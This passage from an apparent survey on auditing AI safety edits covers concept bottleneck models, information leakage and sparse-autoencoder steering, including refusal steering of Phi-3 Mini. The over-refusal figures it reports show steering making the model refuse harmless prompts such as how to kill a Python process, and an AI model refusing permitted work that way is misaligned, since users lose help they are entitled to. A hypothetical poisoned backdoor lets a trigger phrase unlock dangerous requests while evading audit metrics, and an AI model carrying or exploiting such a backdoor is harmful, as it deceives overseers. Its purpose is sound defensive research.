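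Unlike leakage, a side channel has a known location, so an auditor can switch it off and see what changes. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure this by running the model once as usual and once with the channel's value drawn from its average distribution over the training data, so that it no longer depends on the input. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs on which the two predictions agree. Debot and Marra report that models trained only for accuracy rely heavily on their side channels, and that penalizing disagreement between the two runs substantially reduces this reliance.

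The score needs a fairly large test set. By the bound that Debot and Marra use, 1,000 examples pin it down to within 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. (Their worked example gives 2 points, which doesn't follow from their formula.)

Reading the final layer's weights cannot replace this test. Debot and Marra describe a model whose only unnamed unit contains the class label. If the final layer is linear, anyone can see exactly how the model reaches its answer, but all it does is copy that unit, without using the concepts. They also show that even a complete concept set may not be enough. If the label is the XOR of two named concepts, a linear layer cannot compute it from them. The side channel then has to carry the answer even though the concepts determine it, and naming more concepts would not help.

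### Twenty-two concepts for 200 species

Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that leakage is often worth having. Its main experiment uses the bird photographs of Koh and colleagues, in a version that gives each species a fixed profile of 112 yes-or-no concepts. This set is complete by construction. The concepts fall into 28 groups, such as wing colour and size. Espinosa Zarlenga kept seven groups at random, leaving 22 concepts to tell 200 species apart.

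An independently trained CBM, whose label predictor learned from the true concept values, had the least leakage of the baselines and identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model with the same 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed units identified 73.3%. Its training included an extra loss term that rewards correct answers when the concepts are set to their true values.

The hybrid model recognised the concepts about as well as the independent model. Its AUC, the probability that an image with the concept gets a higher score than an image without it, averaged 93.65%, compared with 93.90% for the independent model. A check on concept quality would therefore not have distinguished a model with 500 unnamed units from a model with none.

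Espinosa Zarlenga then asked whether the two models used the concepts in the same way. Both had linear label predictors, so it was possible to list the five inputs with the largest weights for each species and count how many the models shared.

| Models compared | Average overlap in the top five weights |
|---|---|
| Two independent models with different random seeds | 4.45 |
| Hybrid model with the extra loss, and independent model | 4.31 |
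| Hybrid model without the extra loss, and independent model | 2.01 |

If the hybrid model's five inputs had been drawn at random from its 522, the expected overlap would have been about 0.05. The paper concludes that the hybrid model with the extra loss uses the concepts in much the same way as the independent model, and therefore questions whether it is less interpretable.

A top-five list is a poor guide to how much the unnamed units contribute. Suppose that five concepts each have a weight of 1 and 500 unnamed units each have a weight of 0.05. Concept scores lie between 0 and 1, so the five concepts can add at most 5 to a species' total. If every unnamed unit has a strength of 1, together they add 25, yet none appears in the top five. The real imbalance could be larger or smaller, since nothing confined the unnamed units to the range 0 to 1. The accuracy figures are more informative.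 After a user had corrected several concepts, the hybrid model was more accurate than the independent model was with all 22 corrected, so it must have been using information that the true concepts lack.

### When leakage is benign

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. Split each concept's representation into a part C̄ᵢ, which changes when someone sets the concept by hand, and a residual Rᵢ, which doesn't. Let R be all the residuals together, Ĉ₋ᵢ the representations of the other concepts and C₋ᵢ their true values. The conditions are

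sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

localization: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ).

Sufficiency requires the residual to hold all the information about the label that the concepts miss. Localization requires the part that a user can set to have as much effect as the true concept does. Localization fails if the residual also contains a copy of the concept.

Suppose a model classifies four equally common bird species, two of which have black wings, and "black wings" is the only named concept. The concept supplies one of the two bits needed to identify the species. If the residual encodes only which of the two species with that wing color the bird belongs to, it supplies the other bit, and sufficiency and localization both hold. If the residual encodes the species itself, sufficiency still holds but localization fails, because "black wings" adds no further information. A user who corrected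 the wing label might then see no change in the answer.

The extra loss in the bird experiment is the ordinary task loss, computed after overwriting every concept with its true value:

L_int = E[ loss( f(g(x | C := c)), y ) ].

Here g(x | C := c) is the bottleneck after the overwriting, f is the label predictor, and E is the average over the training data. If the label predictor is flexible enough, the lowest loss it can reach for a given residual is

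H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by raising the second, which is the quantity in the sufficiency condition. L_int therefore rewards the model for putting whatever the concepts lack into the residual. In an ordinary CBM, which has no residual, L_int reduces to independent training of the label predictor.

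L_int does not directly enforce localization. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localization follows because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using a concept value that is already there is easier than encoding it again elsewhere. Some evidence for this comes from an ordinary network trained with L_int but without any loss for predicting concepts. The units overwritten during training came to track the 22 concepts, with an average AUC of 80.8%, although the overwriting did introduce the true concept values into training. Espinosa Zarlenga also notes that benign leakage does not guarantee a model that responds well to corrections, because that also depends on the label predictor.

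### Would benign leakage satisfy a safety auditor?

The paper argues on practical grounds that a partial explanation is better than none. When the concept set is incomplete, the choice is between an accurate model whose reasoning is only partly explained and an inaccurate one with the same few concepts. This argument is persuasive for identifying birds, because a wrong species does little harm and a user can check the answer against the photograph.

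The paper adds that even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions when concepts are missing. That seems to conflate explaining why a label is correct with explaining why the model predicted it. A CBM that passes on only a yes or no for each concept may be unable to explain why a bird is a sparrow, but its prediction depends only on those answers, so anyone can reconstruct it exactly. A safety auditor mostly needs the second kind of explanation, because the task is to find out what the model will do, including when it is wrong. The unnamed part of a leaky model can change what the model does without leaving any trace in the concepts.

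A small example shows how far the definitions fall short of guaranteeing safety. Suppose that half of all requests are dangerous and that a named concept detects them perfectly. Someone has poisoned the training data so that the model refuses all dangerous requests except those containing a certain phrase. The phrase occurs in 1% of requests, dangerous or not, and one unnamed unit detects it. The measures are as follows.

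| Measure | Value in the example | Value with no backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information, I(Y; X \| C) | 0.04 bits | 0 bits |
| Completeness score | 0.99 | 1 |
| Sidechannel Independence Score | 99.5% | 100% |
| Localization, left side and right side | 0.99 and 0.96 bits | 1 and 1 bit |

Sufficiency holds exactly, because the unnamed unit carries all of the missing 0.04 bits. But the model complies with every dangerous request that contains the phrase, and an attacker who knew the phrase would always include it. By these standards, the concept set is still nearly complete, the side channel hardly matters and the leakage is benign.

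The measures miss the backdoor because they average over ordinary inputs. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts (features that happen to predict the label in the training data) are a legitimate safety concern, but sets them aside as a problem of neural networks in general. That is fair in a paper about concept models, but an auditor can't ignore them. "Benign" in this technical sense means only that the unnamed information is useful for the task and separate from the named concepts.

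The paper itself connects this to SAEs. It describes steering with features that each respond to a single concept as a form of benign leakage, and localization as a formal version of that ideal. It also observes that interpretability researchers already assume a model will carry more information than their concepts describe, and that they try to confine each concept to a known place.

The comparison fits the design x′ = x + Dv quite well. The edit keeps the original activation, including the information missing from the concept set, and changes only the part that has labels. But the bird models were trained with a signal that tied each concept to its place, which a frozen language model lacks. Localization has to be tested for each SAE feature, and this is hard without true concept values. In the toy dictionary, turning up "dangerous request" also changed the readings for "medicine" and "numbered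 lists".

### Language models built around concepts

A modest concept list can be enough for a classifier with 200 possible answers, but a model that writes text chooses each token from tens of thousands, and no list of topics determines that choice. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) therefore puts an unnamed layer in parallel with the named concepts from the start. Both layers read the hidden state of Llama 3 8B, an open-weight language model, and a linear layer turns their combined output into token probabilities.

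When a model has unnamed units alongside its named concepts, the final layer might rely on the unnamed units and ignore the concepts. To prevent this, the developers used *adversarial training*, in which two parts of a system train against each other. A linear classifier tries to identify the concept from the unnamed layer's output, while the unnamed layer learns to make the classifier's guesses uniform. If the unnamed layer succeeds, the classifier cannot detect the concept in its output, and the final layer has to get that information from the named units. The developers discard the classifier after training.

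To test whether the concepts controlled the output, Sun and colleagues set one concept to 100 and the others to 0, generated text without a prompt, and had a separate classifier judge whether the text belonged to the chosen class. The chance rate in the table is the rate expected if unsteered text were spread evenly over the classes.

| Dataset | Chance | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
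|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (sentiment, 2 classes) | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Yelp reviews (sentiment, 2 classes) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| AG News (topics, 4 classes) | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| DBpedia (topics, 14 classes) | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.76 |

Without the adversarial step, the named units still had some influence on the generated text, but much less than their labels would suggest. On every dataset, their accuracy at detecting concepts was within half a percentage point of the accuracy of the model with that step. On DBpedia, the model without the adversarial step recognised a text's topic 99.3% of the time, but setting a topic by hand produced matching text only 21% of the time. An audit that only tested whether the units detected their labelled concepts would have passed both models.

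Adversarial training removes less than it may appear to, because a linear classifier can miss information that a nonlinear one would find. Suppose that two unnamed units are each +1 or −1 at random, and that the concept is present whenever they match. The pair determines the concept, yet a linear classifier trained to give accurate probabilities will predict 50:50 for every input. Training rewards the unnamed layer for causing this uniform guess. The final layer is also linear, which limits how it can use such a code, but the network could still use it in other ways if more layers followed.

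A larger limitation is that the procedure removes only the concepts on the list. Everything else the model needs to write, from grammar to chemistry, remains in the unnamed layer by design. Sun and colleagues also trained a chatbot with four named units, two that detect harmless and harmful requests and two that steer the response. It detected harmful requests with 99.96% accuracy, and its steering score was 0.91. The units let a user influence whether a response is toxic, but they don't show what a toxic response contains or where the model stores that knowledge.

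Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has tried to shrink the unnamed part of the representation by using a much longer list of concepts. *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes its 8-billion-parameter language model, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The model splits its internal representation into about 33,000 "known" concepts with supervised labels, about 100,000 "discovered" concepts learned without labels, and a residual for the rest. The concepts feed into the token scores through a linear path, so each score breaks down exactly into contributions from individual concepts plus the residual.

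Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a training approach that cuts the direct path from the hidden state to the output and inserts a concept layer. The concept labels apply to chunks of text and record only that a concept is present. A missing label means "unknown", so the labels alone give the model little guidance about when a concept should be inactive.

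On text held back from training, over 84% of the contribution to each token came from the concepts, according to Guide Labs, and removing the residual had only a small effect on several standard benchmarks. Known concepts were detectable with an AUC of 96.2%. These results are good evidence that the model's predictions don't depend mainly on the residual. But the 84% combines known and discovered concepts, and about three-quarters of the concepts are discovered ones, which someone has to interpret afterwards, just as with SAE features. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that some have clear meanings, such as British spelling, typographic errors and broken Unicode characters. The benchmark test also averages over ordinary tasks, and the backdoor example shows that such an average may reveal little about rare behaviour.

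A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training concept units to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. This seems too strong, because the units feed directly into the token scores and changing one changes the output. The objection is more convincing when applied to the labels, since a unit can match its label on the validation text but affect the output through other information it carries, as happened in the leaky CBMs.

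Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes that an auditor first identify the concepts behind a harmful output, such as instructions for an explosive device, and then suppress them while the model runs. This should work where the known concepts produce the behaviour, but if discovered concepts or the residual also contribute, suppressing the known ones may prevent that particular output and leave other routes to the same behaviour. Checking this would require measuring how much the known concepts, the discovered concepts and the residual each contribute to harmful outputs specifically.

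### A safety edit with no feature of its own

Suppose the toy dictionary from the first section had no "dangerous request" feature, and preference training rewards the shift that raising that feature by 2 would have produced. The adapter can still make the shift by raising "medicine" by 1.2 and "numbered lists" by 1.6. The list of edits is complete and arithmetically correct, but an auditor would conclude that training had made the model focus more on medicine and use more lists.

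A penalty on an edit's total size helps only if the dictionary contains the right feature. With "dangerous request" in the dictionary, the edit has a total size of 2, compared with 2.8 for the detour through the other two features, so the penalty favours the accurate description. If that feature is missing, the detour is the only description available. In a real dictionary, a missing direction would probably be spread over more features, so a long list of small changes with unrelated labels may be a sign that the dictionary lacks the concept that training needed.

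If later layers receive only the SAE's reconstruction, or if a LoRA update has to stay within selected decoder directions, behaviour that the available features cannot express should get worse, as accuracy did in the independent bird model. Looser designs, which only start from decoder directions or only penalise chosen features, let training produce the behaviour by another route, which acts as a side channel.

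In SAE edits, behaviour that the dictionary doesn't name will therefore probably appear under the wrong labels or outside the labelled features altogether. Rare behaviours are probably the most likely to be mislabelled or missed, because SAE training minimises average error, and representing a direction that almost never occurs barely reduces that error. If this prediction is right, ablating the edits to features with safety-related labels will often leave much of the new safety behaviour in place, and ablating the edits to features with apparently irrelevant labels will remove some of it.

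## Correcting concepts by hand at test time

Ablating an edit is one kind of intervention, and researchers have tested interventions on CBMs since the first CBMs. Koh and colleagues simulated a doctor who knows the true value of every sign on a knee X-ray. They replaced the predicted signs with the recorded ones, in an order chosen beforehand using separate images, and had the label predictor grade the X-ray again. Correcting two of the ten signs cut the typical error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

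The benefit depended on how Koh and colleagues had trained the model. Before any correction, the independent model was slightly worse than the others, but with all ten signs corrected it was the best, because its label predictor had learned from true values. A joint model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when true values replaced its scores. Corrections also helped less when the label predictor was linear, even though accuracy beforehand was about the same. They could not explain this difference.

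For the bird task, Koh and colleagues also had to choose a number to represent "yes", because the label predictors of the joint and sequential models take logits as input, and logits have no upper limit. They set a present concept to the 95th percentile of its scores on the training images and an absent one to the 5th. A joint model that used probabilities instead had a higher error before correction (22.4% against 19.9%) but responded better to corrections. Anyone who turns up an SAE feature by hand must also choose a value, with even less information to guide the choice.

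### Which concepts to correct first

An expert's time is expensive, so Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared ways of choosing which concepts to correct. They had to correct 43 of the 112 bird concepts to halve the error when they chose at random, but only 12 when they started with the concepts whose scores were closest to 0.5.

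An uncertain concept may have no bearing on the label, though. Another of their criteria therefore ranks concepts by how much a correction would be expected to change the prediction:

ĉ × KL(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ) + (1 − ĉ) × KL(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ).

Here ĉ is the concept's predicted probability, ŷ is the current prediction, and ŷ₁ and ŷ₀ are the predictions after setting the concept to yes or no. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose there are two species and the model gives one of them a probability of 90%. For a concept with ĉ = 0.5 that doesn't affect the label prediction, the formula gives zero. For a concept with ĉ = 0.9, it gives about 0.28 bits if "yes" would raise the species' probability to 95% and "no" would cut it to 10%.

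This ranking did best on photographs of skin lesions among the criteria that don't require knowing the true concepts, though its lead over random choice was smaller than the leads on birds. It needs two runs of the label predictor per concept plus two more, or 226 runs for the birds. These take little compute because the label predictor is small. For a dictionary of 16,000 SAE features, the same procedure would need about 32,000 runs of the language model's later layers for each prompt. An auditor could test only the active features, but would then miss any inactive feature that matters when someone increases its activation.

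### When the right value does harm

When every concept was corrected, the error on birds fell to zero, but the error on skin lesions stayed around 29%. Shin and colleagues reproduced this kind of gap with synthetic data. The final error was about 13% when half the relevant concepts were hidden and zero when none were. On the skin lesions, corrections increased the error of the joint and sequential models, whichever concepts were corrected first. They suspect that leakage and the limited concept list are the causes.

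Shin and colleagues also found a failure caused by the correction method rather than the model. When a bird's wing is out of view, a common practice is to set all its wing-colour concepts to zero. They applied this rule to images on which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so the corrections should have changed nothing. The error rose to more than seven times its original level. The rule marks colours that can't be seen as absent, so a black tern with a hidden wing is recorded as not having black wings. Koh and colleagues had avoided the problem by correcting only visible parts.

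A correction can also fail because the input is unusual. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, added specks of black and white noise to test images and then corrected the concepts by hand. An ordinary CBM with every concept corrected was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, because the corrections had replaced its entire bottleneck with constants. A concept embedding model remained much less accurate on noisy images. Correcting one of its concepts selects the "present" or "absent" vector, but the model computes both vectors from the image, so the noise still affects whichever one is selected. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this *leakage poisoning*.

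They propose a minimum standard for corrections: on any kind of input, the corrected model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that sees only the corrected concepts. Their own model, MixCEM, tries to meet it by building each concept vector as

constant + (1 − H(p)) × part computed from the image,

where p is the predicted probability of the concept and H(p) its entropy in bits. At p = 0.99 the model keeps 92% of the image-dependent part, and at p = 0.7 it keeps 12%. The method relies on noise making the concept predictions less certain, which it did in these experiments.

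On clean bird photographs with only a quarter of the concepts available, MixCEM was 74.5% accurate, about the same as a concept embedding model, while an ordinary CBM was 56.5% accurate. On noisy inputs, MixCEM usually met the standard, except on CIFAR-10 and briefly on a set of celebrity faces. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when the noise is so bad that the expert can't recognise the concept either. It would presumably also fail on an input that misleads the model without lowering its confidence.

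Reducing leakage in general seems to make corrections more dependable. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rose steadily with each corrected group of concepts in models trained with a penalty on excess information. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tested both correct and wrong concept values. Models that bypassed their concepts less gained more from correct values and lost more from wrong ones. Testing wrong values is therefore a useful check, since a concept probably has little influence on the model if setting it wrongly does no harm.

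The edit x′ = x + Dv keeps the whole original activation, so in this respect it is more like a concept embedding model than an ordinary CBM. Setting one feature to a fixed value keeps all the other information about the prompt, including whatever makes a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safety training) different from ordinary text. The same setting could therefore work on plain harmful requests but fail on disguised ones.

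### Turning up refusal in Phi-3 Mini

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tested such a setting on Phi-3 Mini, a small language model with extensive safety training. Their SAE read the activation after the sixth layer and had 24,576 features, of which 32 could be active on any token.

To find a refusal feature, O'Brien and colleagues asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features were active while it refused. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens. The team then amplified candidates from this set while the model answered 250 questions from Wild Guard, a set of harmful and harmless prompts. Five features increased refusals, and feature 22373 did so most consistently. The team did not rely on machine-written labels, which can fail to predict what steering a feature will do.

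The edit itself is simple. *Clamping* replaces the feature's strength f with a fixed value on every token, and the reconstruction error is added back, so a clamp of 12 gives

x′ = x + (12 − f)d,

where d is the feature's decoder direction. The table compares two clamp values with a system prompt, a standing instruction that told the model to consider safety before answering. XSTest is a second set of harmful and harmless prompts, the latter including "How can I kill a Python process?". Crescendo is an attack that works towards a harmful request over several turns.

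| Measure | No steering | Clamp 10 | Clamp 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused, Wild Guard | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Harmless prompts refused, Wild Guard | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Harmful prompts refused, XSTest | 90.5% | 92.0% | 94.0% | 96.5% |
| Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% | 55.2% |
| Crescendo attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
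| MMLU (exam questions) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% | 67.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

The feature also controls refusal of requests that don't involve firebombs. At a clamp of 12, the success rate of Crescendo attacks that asked for malware fell from 80% to 40%. But steering made Phi-3 Mini refuse more without making it more selective. On Wild Guard, its refusal rate was higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones by 52 percentage points before steering, 50 at a clamp of 10, and 28 at a clamp of 12. In a similar experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a clamp of 2.5 widened this gap from 57 points to 68, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 79% to 61%.

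Some extra refusals of harmless prompts are to be expected, because the clamp sets a refusal feature to 12 even when someone asks about Python. On such prompts the value is deliberately wrong, whereas a correction to a concept bottleneck model (CBM) replaces a wrong score with the right one.

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered model's answers to general benchmarks, yet its accuracy fell in every category of exam question, including mathematics. On multiple-choice questions, it picked option C far more often than any other. When they instead turned up a feature that made the model discuss Western philosophy, accuracy could fall even further than with the refusal feature, and the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from this way of steering, not from a trade-off between safety and ability.

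O'Brien and colleagues do not establish the mechanism. One possible cause is that the language model is frozen, so its later layers were never trained with a feature held at 12 on every token. By contrast, an independent CBM's label predictor is trained on true concept values, and the L_int loss provides similar training.

### Choosing features for each prompt

One remedy is to steer less often and more selectively. In *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjust only the features that matter for a particular task. They tested the method on Gemma-2-2B-it for safety, fairness and truthfulness, and report better control than other methods with no general loss of text quality. This need not contradict the Phi-3 Mini results, because a model can write well and still make arithmetic mistakes.

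Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *DSPA*, choose a different set of features for each prompt. They use one SAE at an early layer to describe the prompt and another at a later layer to steer the response. From about 61,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, they compute a table A. Its entry for prompt feature i and response feature j is

Aᵢⱼ = average of gᵢ × (share of tokens with j active in the preferred response − the same share in the rejected response),

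where gᵢ is 1 if feature i is unusually common in the prompt and 0 otherwise. This requires no gradient training, only counting.

Suppose there are four prompts, two of them medical, and j is a feature for filler phrases. In the medical examples, j is active on 10% and 20% of tokens in the preferred responses and on 30% in both rejected ones. The differences are −0.2 and −0.1, so the entry for "medical question" and "filler phrases" is −0.3/4 = −0.075. For a new medical prompt, this entry helps suppress filler phrases.

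For each new prompt, the method takes the 32 most common prompt features, adds up their rows of A and selects the 16 response features with the lowest totals. As the model writes each token, the method lowers any of those 16 features that are active by a fifth of the strongest active feature's strength, stopping at zero. If the strongest feature has a strength of 20, a filler feature at 9 drops to 5, one at 3 drops to 0 and an inactive one stays as it is.

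The next table gives each model's scores on MT-Bench, where a language model rates conversations out of 10, and AlpacaEval, where a language model compares responses with those of a reference model. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the weights on preference pairs without a reward model. "Fixed features" means steering the same SAE features on every prompt.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
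|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.91 / 17.5 | 4.39 / 21.1 | 4.12 / 13.5 |
| Prompt instruction | 3.84 / 15.3 | 4.60 / 22.5 | 3.88 / 11.7 |
| Fixed features | 3.49 / 9.3 | 4.33 / 13.6 | 3.24 / 8.6 |
| DSPA | 4.39 / 19.3 | 5.02 / 20.0 | 4.86 / 17.8 |
| DPO | 4.36 / 15.8 | 5.05 / 17.4 | 5.52 / 24.6 |

Choosing features per prompt clearly beat using a fixed set. DSPA was competitive with DPO on the Gemma models but well behind it on Qwen. However, DSPA needs much less compute. Training Qwen with DPO took nearly 12 hours on four L40S graphics cards, while building the table took about a fifteenth of that time on one card. With only 250 preference examples, DSPA scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench for all three models.

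Stable multiple-choice scores are weak evidence that an edit has done no damage. DSPA hardly changed these scores, including MMLU, which is much better than the collapse in Phi-3 Mini. But steering fixed features also left them about the same, and it made open-ended responses clearly worse.

Wedgwood and colleagues also examined what the edits change by having a language model describe and categorize the 50 features that DSPA most tends to suppress in Gemma-2-9B. The model classified 34 as managing the flow of conversation, such as filler phrases and polite openings, compared with 15 of 50 randomly chosen features. Only one, the second-ranked suppressed feature, was directly about safety. It was labeled "Questions or statements involving illegal or clearly harmful activities".

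An auditor who read that line could reasonably conclude either that suppressing the feature might make the model write less about crime or that it might make the model worse at noticing when a request is criminal. The auditor couldn't tell which from the label, and Wedgwood and colleagues ran no safety benchmarks that could settle the question. They caution that the labels are approximate and that nobody has checked them systematically.

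### Simpler methods, and a dispute about feature selection

If listing an edit doesn't reveal its effects, SAE steering needs some other advantage over simpler methods. In *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering language models towards chosen concepts, simple baselines outperformed SAEs, which suggests that SAE steering has no performance advantage. This is a serious problem for anyone proposing SAEs as a practical control, but it provides little evidence about whether edits made through features are easier to audit.

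One reply was that researchers had been steering the wrong features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives each feature two scores. Both use the tokens that the feature's decoder direction would promote if it fed straight into the model's final layer. The *input score* measures how well those tokens match the text on which the feature is active. The *output score* measures how well they match the change in the model's output when the feature is turned up.

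Features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they appeared relevant to the concept. This is a problem for auditors who rely on the usual labels, because a feature can have an accurate label and still be poor at controlling the concept its label describes. The evidence comes from steering one feature at a time in Gemma 2 models, and Arad and colleagues say that how several features combine or interfere remains an open question.

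In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used a supervised procedure to select and label features, and came close to the LoRA result on AxBench. They also found that features chosen using only the interpretability-based parts of the procedure were "surprisingly causal" of their labels. This is the best evidence here that labels can predict effects. But the procedure starts with a known concept and searches for features that suit it, whereas an auditor starts with a list of features that somebody else, or a training algorithm, has already changed.

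Researchers usually choose features by how strongly their activity correlates with a behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested this approach across several tasks and steering methods and found that the top-scoring features were not the most effective set. It suggests adding related features, since a large dictionary may split one concept among several features. DSPA selects features by a similar correlation, so it may miss some that would have worked as well as those it changed.

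### What to expect from trained edits

The edit to Phi-3 Mini applies feature 22373 at strength 12 to every token. That description is complete, and anyone can undo the edit by removing that setting. But an auditor who saw a label such as "refusal" would not have expected accuracy on school mathematics to fall by more than half, or the model to favour option C. Auditors can see exactly what a hand-set edit changes, but they still have to run the model to learn the edit's effects.

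An adapter that learns how much to adjust each feature on each token should do less damage than clamping features to constant values. Its training can reward good responses and penalise bad ones, so it would soon remove an edit that ruined the model's writing. But problems that don't show up in the training data could survive, just as the damage from clamping didn't show up in multiple-choice scores.

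A trained edit will probably be harder to correct by hand, because training adjusts all its parts together. Suppose an adapter turns up a refusal feature, which impairs arithmetic, and turns down a feature labelled "short lists", which offsets that damage. An auditor who deleted the change to "short lists" because it looked irrelevant would make the model worse at arithmetic. If the auditor deleted the change to refusal instead, the change to "short lists" would remain with no damage to offset.

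If this is right, removing a single item from a trained edit will often have effects that the item's label doesn't suggest, and the effects of removing each item separately won't add up to the effect of removing the whole edit. The mismatch should be larger on jailbreaks and other prompts unlike the training data, because the original activation still passes through. The prediction would be wrong if single removals mostly did what their labels suggest and their effects added up even on unusual prompts.

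## Preference training through features in Gemma 2

The most direct test of trained edits is Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL), in which Ferrao and colleagues trained an adapter to turn SAE features up and down in the open-weight models Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The idea began with tic-tac-toe. The forum post *Alignment Does Not Need to Be Opaque* reports that a prototype improved Llama 3 8B's performance at the game by 50%. On the Gemma models, FSRL lowered the preference loss as intended, and an audit of the features it used pointed to a plausible fault in the training data. But the trained models lost most of their mathematical ability and often produced garbled text.

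### From activation to correction

The adapter reads the whole activation x at layer 12 and computes one number for each feature in the dictionary, z = Ux + b. It then applies *soft thresholding*,

v = sign(z) × max(|z| − τ, 0),

which sets every entry within τ of zero to exactly zero and moves the others towards zero by τ. Strengths can't go below zero, so the new strengths are f′ = ReLU(f + v). The frozen decoder turns the difference into a correction:

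x′ = x + D(f′ − f).

In the toy dictionary, the activation (4, 1) gave strengths of 3 for "medicine", 0 for "numbered lists" and 1 for "dangerous request". Suppose the adapter computes z = (0.05, 0.6, −1.5) and τ is 0.1. Then v = (0, 0.5, −1.4), the new strengths are (3, 0.5, 0), and the activation becomes (3.4, 0.7). The adapter has switched on "numbered lists", which had a strength of 0 in the SAE's output. The floor at zero also limited the change in "dangerous request" to −1 instead of −1.4, so an auditor should log f′ − f instead of v.

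The 2B model's dictionary has 65,536 features, so U has about 151 million entries. Each row of U is the direction in the activation that triggers one feature, and these directions have no labels. Training minimises the preference loss plus α times the sum of the absolute values in v, where α is 0.1 for the 2B model and 0.01 for the 9B model. The trained adapters steered an average of 95 features per token in the 2B model and 58 in the 9B model. In the 2B model, the choice of which features to steer can alone carry about 1,000 bits per token.

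Ferrao and colleagues chose layer 12 because it gave the lowest loss in trial runs at four depths. They also cite a linear classifier trained to distinguish preferred from rejected responses using the activation at the last token. It was right 54.75% of the time at layer 12 and 54% at layer 6, which is too small a difference to support either layer. But the low accuracy suggests that no single direction at this layer separates good responses from bad ones. Steering with a fixed vector on every token confirmed this. The best fixed vector reduced the 2B model's preference loss from 6.99 to 5.39, while the adapter reduced it to 2.58.

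### What the loss rewards

The training pairs came from UltraFeedback, a general collection of prompts and responses that Wedgwood and colleagues also used for DSPA. Write a⁺ and a⁻ for the average log-probability per token of the preferred and rejected responses. At the settings Ferrao and colleagues used, the SimPO loss is

−log σ( 10(a⁺ − a⁻) − 5 ).

A model that assigned both responses the same likelihood per token would have a loss of 5.01. A pair with a loss of 2.58 has a gap of 0.25 between a⁺ and a⁻, half the target gap of 0.5 set by the margin. At that point, the gradient toward a wider gap is still 92% of its maximum size.

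The loss depends only on the gap between a⁺ and a⁻, so it can improve while both responses become less likely. Suppose a⁺ falls from −1.0 to −3.0 and a⁻ falls from −0.9 to −3.3. The loss drops from 6.0 to 2.1, although the typical probability of a token in the preferred response falls from 37% to 5%. The lost probability goes to other text, which may be much worse than either response. Training won't necessarily remove an edit that ruins the model's writing, because SimPO scores only ready-made responses, not text the model generates itself.

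### How far the edit resembles LoRA

Ferrao and colleagues argue that every FSRL update is a restricted kind of LoRA update. As long as the same features stay beyond the threshold, v changes linearly with x. Let M be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each of those features and a 0 for the rest. If we ignore the floor at zero, the steered activation is x + DMUx plus a constant. A later weight matrix W then produces

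Wx′ = (W + WDMU)x + constant.

Apart from the constant, steering therefore has the same effect on this matrix's output as adding WDMU to W. The update's rank is at most the number of steered features, so at most 95 for 95 features, in a space of 2,304 dimensions. For an auditor, the update also has an advantage over ordinary LoRA, whose two factors can be remixed without changing their product. Here, each steered feature contributes one column of WD, which inherits the feature's label.

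The equivalence holds only one token at a time. LoRA applies the same BA to every token, while M changes whenever a different set of features crosses the threshold, so there may be no single low-rank update that reproduces the adapter. The proof also assumes a network without residual connections. In a real transformer, x′ also reaches later layers by a path that skips W, and changing W doesn't reproduce that effect.

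Ferrao and colleagues claim that theorems about what LoRA can express also apply to FSRL, including that a high enough rank can turn one model into another with the same architecture. They get a high enough rank by counting the dimensions that all the updates span across different inputs. That total can be large even if the update on each token is small, but no token receives the combined update. The theorems seem to offer little assurance about an adapter at a single layer.

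### Lower loss, broken models

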